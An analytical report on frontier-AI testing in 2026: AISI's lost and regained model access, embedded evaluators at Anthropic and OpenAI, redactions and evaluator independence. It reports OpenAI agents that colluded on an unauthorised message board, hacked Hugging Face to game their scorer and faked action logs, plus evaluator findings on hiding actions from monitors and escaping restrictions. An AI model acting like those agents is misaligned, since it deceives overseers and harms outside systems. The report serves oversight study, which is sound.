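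The argument applies better to foreign companies than to AISI. AISI usually runs models on the developer's own systems and reports weaknesses to the developer, whose fixes also protect American users. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a model that only Americans have tested could launch with flaws that AISI would have caught.

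The US government may also have had unstated motives. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Chatham House points to anxiety about China obtaining the most advanced capabilities. Neither explanation is based on a public statement about AISI, but CAISI's mandate to guard against burdensome foreign regulation suggests that McBride's is at least plausible.

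### Why developers go along

Anthropic had good reason to take the White House's request seriously, even though it was not a law. The June order had kept the company's newest public model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic was also in a legal battle with the Pentagon, which earlier that year had made it the first American company to be labelled a "supply chain risk". RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse the government voluntary access. By September, according to the Financial Times report, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, so another shutdown would have come at a very bad time.

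OpenAI had no comparable dispute, but in June it too had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. RUSI notes that good relations with the American security establishment can also bring lucrative contracts. AISI can't threaten developers or offer them anything on that scale.

RUSI proposes a shared standard for who gets access to frontier models and when. A standard would make pressure from Washington easier to resist, though it wouldn't remove it. Each company currently negotiates alone and in private. If all the large developers had publicly promised AISI a minimum period of access to each new model, the White House would have to ask them all to break that promise, and outsiders would be more likely to notice.

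### What Britain had to bargain with

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a protectionist shift among American AI companies that would extend beyond testing. The newspaper had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if ordinary users, including British companies, lost access to the newest models.

The British government did not publicly criticise anyone. In June, the minister in the Lords was asked about the export controls and said it was not for her to discuss American decisions. In its statement on Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office stressed how closely AISI works with its partners, "including Anthropic". Complaining would have put the remaining access at risk. But the government's silence left Parliament with little information when it was already finding AISI hard to reach. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business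 and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter sent to de Zoete on 7 September, that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until that week.

AISI's main asset was the quality of its work. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star. The minister told the Lords that AISI gets early access because developers respect it.

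That reputation helps to persuade a developer, but in September AISI had to persuade the White House. Its best argument there was that it had testing capacity the Americans lacked. Whether that argument changed anyone's mind isn't public. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. On either account, AISI regained its access through diplomacy.

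The British government's longer-term plan is to make Britain a supplier of technologies that other countries can't do without. It has put £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware and £500 million into British AI firms. If American developers came to depend on British chips, the US government might be more reluctant to cut Britain off, but that is years away at best. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued that Britain could train its own model for millions of pounds rather than billions. That might make public services less dependent on American companies, but it wouldn't help AISI examine the next version of Claude or ChatGPT.

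Others wanted new legal powers. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a law letting the institute delay or block a dangerous model in Britain. The minister confirmed the tests but did not take up the request. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, similarly wrote in September that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth".

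Such a law would help against a reluctant developer, but it couldn't override an American export order. A company subject to both would probably obey the order and keep the model out of Britain. The law would be more useful if the White House only made an informal request, because the company could reply that it had no choice.

Narayan himself conceded most of this in October, when he warned that Britain can't count on any arrangement lasting. He told Bloomberg that conversations he had had made him "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. That gives Britain less assurance than a right to test would, and little assurance about the generation after that. McBride goes further and calls any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too harsh, since AISI could still test public and open-weight models and do its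 own research, but Britain would be unwise to plan as if its early access were secure.

### The EU's position

The EU has the legal powers that AISI lacks, but it still got access to Mythos later than Britain. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls ended the offer within days. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have.

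ENISA negotiated to get Mythos 5, much as AISI does to get its models, but the EU AI Office can demand access. RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. This is understandable, since revealing a weakness to the Office could lead to a fine, whereas AISI responds with advice. Legal powers can therefore make voluntary cooperation harder to get, which may be one reason ENISA received the model first.

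It is uncertain whether the AI Office could have demanded Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had offered the model only to American organisations, so it could have argued that the model was not on the European market. The Office could have replied that Fable 5.1, which has identical weights, was on general release. Anthropic also has an Irish subsidiary that is the official provider of its models in Europe, so the Office would have had a company in the EU to fine.

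If an American order had forbidden Anthropic to comply, the company would have had to break either American or EU law. The EU's strongest penalty, withdrawing the model from its market, would hurt European businesses as well as Anthropic. But the threat of losing such a large market would at least give a developer a reason to argue Europe's case in Washington, and Britain can't make a comparable threat.

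Smaller countries have even less to bargain with. In July, a South Korean official told MLex that American influence over the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national institutes. RUSI expects countries that the US shuts out to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Institutes in the excluded countries could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they would learn little about the most capable American models.

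## How private evaluators work inside AI companies

Until 2026, most contracts between developers and private evaluators let them test a model only from outside the company. By November of that year, six METR employees had laptops and office space at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to give four organisations access.

### The terms of a contract

A contract's scope sets out the questions that evaluators may try to answer. In July 2026, OpenAI agreed on seven questions with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, before they investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the questions, which include what instructions the models had and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the hacking test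 had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were good enough, so a reader of the report might not learn whether OpenAI had been careless.

The contract also sets out what evaluators can see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) divides access into infrastructure, staff and documents, and recommends using all three so that each can be checked against the others. For example, a company may state in a document that its monitoring system covers every AI agent. An evaluator with access to the system can test that, and an engineer may mention an undocumented exception.

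Most assessments so far have lasted for a fixed period, which lets both sides plan their staff time. But evaluators may run out of time, or ignore an unexpected finding because following it up would make them late. An assessment can instead continue until the evaluators have answered the agreed questions, although the two sides may disagree about when that is. A third option is for evaluators to stay at the company with no set end date.

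Confidentiality terms protect the developer's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A developer can also require evaluators to use company devices, or bar them from joining a competitor for a time afterwards. Similarly, certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

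A developer's right to redact a report may cover anything non-public or only a few named categories. If evaluators aren't allowed to say that something was redacted, readers can't distinguish a thin investigation from a thorough one whose evidence the developer removed.

A developer may also want to delay publication, and OpenAI's November agreements let OpenAI request a delay. A short delay is reasonable if the report describes a weakness the company hasn't fixed, but a long one can make the findings useless, because the company may have replaced the model and the safeguards before the report is published.

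Finally, the contract can specify who must be told about a serious finding. If evaluators report only to the team whose work they are criticising, that team can ignore them. Charnock and colleagues consider three alternatives: a senior employee responsible for safety, the board or another oversight body, and a government.

A contract can't guarantee that an evaluator's report will stay private. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered the company to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An AI developer can still require evaluators to warn it about such a demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment.

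### From outside testing to embedded assessment

METR's first tests of frontier models were informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes them as pilots and says METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. Developers gave METR some non-public access and computing credits, and it tested what it could with them.

Evaluators usually did this work through an external interface, or API. Testing a model this way tells them little about how the company uses the model internally, which has become a larger part of the risk. Developers now let AI agents write software and run experiments inside the company, often with access to sensitive systems. Whether anyone would notice an agent misbehaving depends on the company's monitoring, which an outsider can't see through an API.

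METR first approached this problem by reading documents. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own assessment with METR, which published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in October 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would start assessing the risk from each company as a whole, rather than from one model at a time.

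A document review can expose a weak argument without supplying better evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The case included a survey of how staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR needed direct access to the data to produce better evidence.

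METR had already tried working inside Anthropic on a different problem. In March 2026, its researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available throughout.

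Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some, but not all, attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. The models available in March were also poor at planning such attacks and had little information about the systems monitoring them. This was reassuring, but it will become less so as models improve.

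Some of the weaknesses depended on details of Anthropic's infrastructure that an outsider was unlikely to guess, so testing through an API would probably have missed them. But the pilot involved one person and covered only part of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues found no sign in METR's account that Rein had checked whether alerts reached a human reviewer quickly enough.

The public learned little at first. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and even within METR only some staff saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May, as part of a wider report on risks at several companies.

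OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the OpenAI laptops they used never left the building. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

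OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they said they expected more transparency in future. The exercise was a useful security test for OpenAI, but it mainly gave outsiders evidence that the monitoring had contained serious flaws.

### Six days at OpenAI

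The Hugging Face investigation overlapped with that pilot but produced a much fuller public account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days.

If OpenAI had not allowed visits beyond the original two days, the investigators would have published a less accurate report. At first they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, and they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an unauthorised message board. This set partly overlapped with the first, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after receiving it.

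They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had hacking tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked parts of the record of their actions.

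The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing it too. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used AI agents to read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the misbehaviour, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for its models.

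OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Such a statement has little downside for the developer and makes a redacted report much easier to trust.

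OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. It ran to 37 pages and the independent report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking it was outside their scope. On the LessWrong forum's copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a commenter accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

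The comment is a little unfair, since OpenAI gave the investigators more time and data than it first agreed to. But the commenter was right about the scope, because a crash investigator would want to know why the safeguards failed, and OpenAI had excluded that question.

### Anthropic and OpenAI open their doors

That September, both companies promised to go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

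CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish during negotiations, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. To judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that a company considers crucial intellectual property. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

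Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

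Anthropic also requires evaluators to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo are the best documented. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of what OpenAI may withhold. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the other three.

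| Term | Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 | OpenAI's terms, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it. METR: alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: the inner workings of models during training |
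| People and duration | Six METR employees, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months |
| Systems and data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Apollo: only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold more for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
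| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | METR publishes without Anthropic's approval | Apollo: two public reports. Goodfire also publishes, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

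Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an engineer's offhand remark published as fact. But it also weakens one of the main reasons for talking to staff, which is that they may know about problems the company has never recorded.

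Critics thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, and OpenAI's reply. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved.

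Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict, though he praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. He also pointed out that OpenAI had linked the programme to its White House commitments without mentioning Altman's pledge. The evidence supports the critics on access, since an employee can usually talk to colleagues without the company choosing which ones. But OpenAI agreed to show Apollo training data, rewards and intermediate versions of its models, which is far more than a tester sees through an API.

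### How fast AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The most revealing embedded work so far took place under an earlier agreement, which gave METR weaker publication rights than it got in October. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They interviewed employees and examined data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. METR published its findings on 5 November.

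METR's main conclusion was that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The strongest numerical evidence came from an index Anthropic uses to combine scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to in two.

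METR needed inside access to produce this estimate. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. An outsider using only public models would have seen a smaller change, or might have doubted there was one.

METR then asked what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply started adding computing power faster. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Roughly, if the rate of progress had risen from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

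In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend days waiting for an experiment to finish.

The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the acceleration could grow if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

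### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on the redacted information, which they did. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, includes METR's statement that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also supplied a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

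Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that some of the redactions concerned possible obstacles to faster progress. Readers therefore know that METR saw no major obstacle but can't examine much of the reasoning. They also lack some of the numbers, because the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

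Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public couldn't assess this evidence itself and had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. This was less of a problem in the Hugging Face report, where readers could see enough of the models' messages to judge some of the conclusions themselves.

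Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

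The roadmap argument is a good one. If a particular training method had doubled a company's pace, publishing it would help every competitor do the same. But Anthropic also has the most commercial reason to hide the information most useful to competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction it could justify on safety grounds alone. METR is better placed to judge. Its October terms limit redactions to narrow categories and let it publicly dispute particular ones. METR's next report on Anthropic will show whether these terms make more of the evidence public.

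A British parliamentary committee tried to get the evidence sooner. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the MP who had earlier pressed AISI about Mythos 5.1, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the missing information with the committee. Like McCandlish, she acknowledged that withholding the information weakened outside verification, and she called this a trade-off Anthropic was still assessing.

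Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that this didn't prevent it from sharing a copy in confidence. He asked for one by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced his concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument was stronger. White's concern was about competitors, and a confidential copy would not reach them unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic may reasonably worry about leaks from a committee of politicians, but it could address that by letting a few members read the report in a secure room. It could also let AISI, which already handles developers' secrets, read the evidence and tell the committee whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

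### Designing a better assessment

Charnock and colleagues describe the decisions a developer and an evaluator must make before an embedded assessment, and recommend a choice for each.

| Decision | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How to gather evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work, and a reason for any refusal |
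| How long to stay | Fixed period, flexible period, continuous | Continuous |
| When to assess | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All of them, in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
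| Who hears about serious findings | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body. Later, a government if other routes fail |

The Hugging Face incident shows why they want evaluators to test the monitoring directly. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests where the incident began. An evaluator who checked only the percentage would have been reassured, but asking which activities made up the remainder might have revealed the gap.

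For alignment, the researchers want evaluators to test versions of a model saved during training as well as the finished one. A worrying tendency might appear halfway through training and then seem to disappear, either because it has gone away or because the model has learned to hide it. Evaluators would also ask whether the company's alignment methods are likely to work on its models three, six and twelve months later.

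Companies change their internal systems all the time, so a three-week review soon goes out of date. Staying continuously would avoid this problem, but few organisations can do this work, and staff who move into a developer's office can't also test models before release. The Hugging Face investigation needed three experienced researchers for a single incident.

The proposal is stricter about redactions than the agreement behind METR's November report. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. Such reporting would have helped after the OpenAI pilot, when outsiders had to rely on the company's statement that it had patched the flaws.

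One option in the paper would undermine these recommendations. To reassure developers who worry about bad publicity, it suggests an exit clause that could let them withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish. A developer could then see the findings and cancel the report, so readers would learn mainly about the assessments that went well.

### Whom the evaluators serve

Some researchers doubt that embedding is the right approach. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public sees. It argues that treating this as normal reinforces "a narrow, developer-centered purpose" for evaluation and leaves evaluators open to capture, or coming to serve the industry they are supposed to check.

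Kalkar and colleagues also think embedded evaluators concentrate on too few problems. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know whether the whole system works fairly with the employer's own data, and a METR researcher testing Anthropic's agent monitoring can't answer that question. They want evaluators who can examine AI where people use it, and public rules on which systems need checking.

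The record partly supports them. In the early pilots, developers received detailed security reports, while the public got much less detail. OpenAI chose which of its employees Apollo could interview. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners who work inside large banks, but unlike METR, which was invited, bank examiners have legal authority to be there.

Yet embedded evaluators have published findings the companies might have preferred to keep quiet. Less than two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company's progress had doubled in speed. METR needed access to unreleased models to show this, so an evaluator that refused all company terms would have kept its independence but missed the finding.

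Kalkar and colleagues are right that embedding evaluators in AI developers can't replace checks on how hospitals, banks and employers use AI. But it is currently the only way for outsiders to get evidence about risks inside the developers themselves. The most useful reforms would change the terms on which evaluators publish. An embedded evaluator can serve the public if it can publish bad findings, and the evidence for them, without the developer being able to stop it.

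## How evaluators' reputations depend on the companies they test

An evaluator with the right to publish bad findings may still hesitate to do so if it wants to test the developer's next model. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that falls out with one can't easily replace it.

### How access becomes standing

An evaluator's access to models and its reputation reinforce each other. When a developer lets an evaluator examine an unreleased model, the evaluator publishes results that nobody else could have obtained. Those results attract attention, money and skilled staff, which make the evaluator an obvious choice for the next developer that wants outside testing.

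METR cites its work with AI companies when it raises money. In November 2025, it told donors that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. One was a new programme of risk assessments in partnership with AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot, which METR's *Why donate?* now presents as a reason to give. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the pilot's findings to supporters. In September, according to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive singled out METR as a suitable evaluator in the essay that promised outsiders deeper access. A month later, METR had six people working inside Anthropic.

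The programme is also vulnerable to any one of the four companies withdrawing. It aims to judge whether the frontier industry as a whole poses a serious near-term risk of losing control of its models, and METR could not judge that from the other three companies alone, however good its work there. The company that withdrew would lose much less, because it could invite another evaluator.

AISI's reputation similarly depends on access. In April 2026, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. He said that AISI had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that its findings led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". He was using AISI's voluntary access to argue that compulsion was unnecessary. That argument would be much weaker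 if a leading developer stopped cooperating, so ministers have their own reason to avoid offending leading developers. This may help explain why they said so little when AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1.

The number of models tested is also a poor measure of how well the arrangement works, because it would be the same whether AISI had each model for a day or a month.

An evaluator in this position might soften its findings to protect its access, and the temptation to do so depends partly on where it gets its money and staff. A developer might also use the evaluator's reputation to make its models look safer than the evaluator believes they are.

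### Who pays

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. AISI is among its funders, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice.

Donors can bias an evaluator too. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI, and donors who give because they share that fear may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones. METR therefore has some reason to exaggerate risks as well as to play them down, and these pressures don't necessarily cancel out.

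METR accepts free computing credits from the companies it works with, and discloses this. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits, 8% of what METR had sought to fund one line of work for a year. Credits are less corrupting than cash because nobody can take them as personal income. But an evaluator that relies on them would have to raise more money or run fewer tests if a company stopped supplying them.

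Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic ruled out evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Yet it will pay Accenture directly for evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

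Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may satisfy the rule on financial dependence. But a harsh report could damage a profitable partnership. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a developer should have no other major dealings with it. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding aren't settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

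Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

An evaluator that refuses company money still competes with companies for staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs people who could otherwise work for a developer. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI in two years has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever METR's policy is.

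The AI researcher Paul Christiano's career shows how small this field is. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and headed safety at the US institute from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its committee overseeing OpenAI's safety and security, and he still advises CAISI, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He also leads the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

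Christiano advises a government body that tests OpenAI's models, and he also helps oversee OpenAI. Nothing in his public statements suggests leniency. In a 2026 lecture series, he argued that the risk of an AI takeover is exceptionally high and that the industry should probably slow down now. Both organisations presumably want him for his expertise. But outsiders have to take his impartiality on trust, and a public list of the CAISI matters he stays out of would make it easier to trust him.

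Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. They would also make it harder for evaluators to hire staff, which is a serious drawback in a field with so few experts.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

In 2026, British officials and politicians differed in how they judged a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised two prime ministers. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September, Anthropic announced that he would lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

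Officials had known since 31 July. The science minister told the House of Commons science committee in a letter that they had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and he couldn't use ARIA's information to help the company.

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, was not satisfied. In her letter of 4 September to Narayan, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford decided to resign two days later, saying that he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

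He agreed to stay until 6 November under tighter rules. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

ARIA doesn't test frontier models, so the case isn't evidence that anyone influenced AISI. But Clifford's new job covers Anthropic's relations with the British government, which negotiates with the company over AISI's access, and he knows that government from the inside. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* reports that Tom Brake of Unlock Democracy, a campaign group, said a company gains a huge advantage when someone brings it such knowledge soon after leaving government. It also notes that Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain set up its AI institute, has taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. Officials and ministers who decide whether to regulate AI companies can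 see that those companies hire people who have left government.

### Evidence that evaluators soften their findings

There is no known case of AISI, CAISI or METR changing a conclusion to keep a developer's favour. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see the drafts. An evaluator could also soften a report without writing anything false, by choosing a narrower question or leaving out a worrying result that it wasn't sure of.

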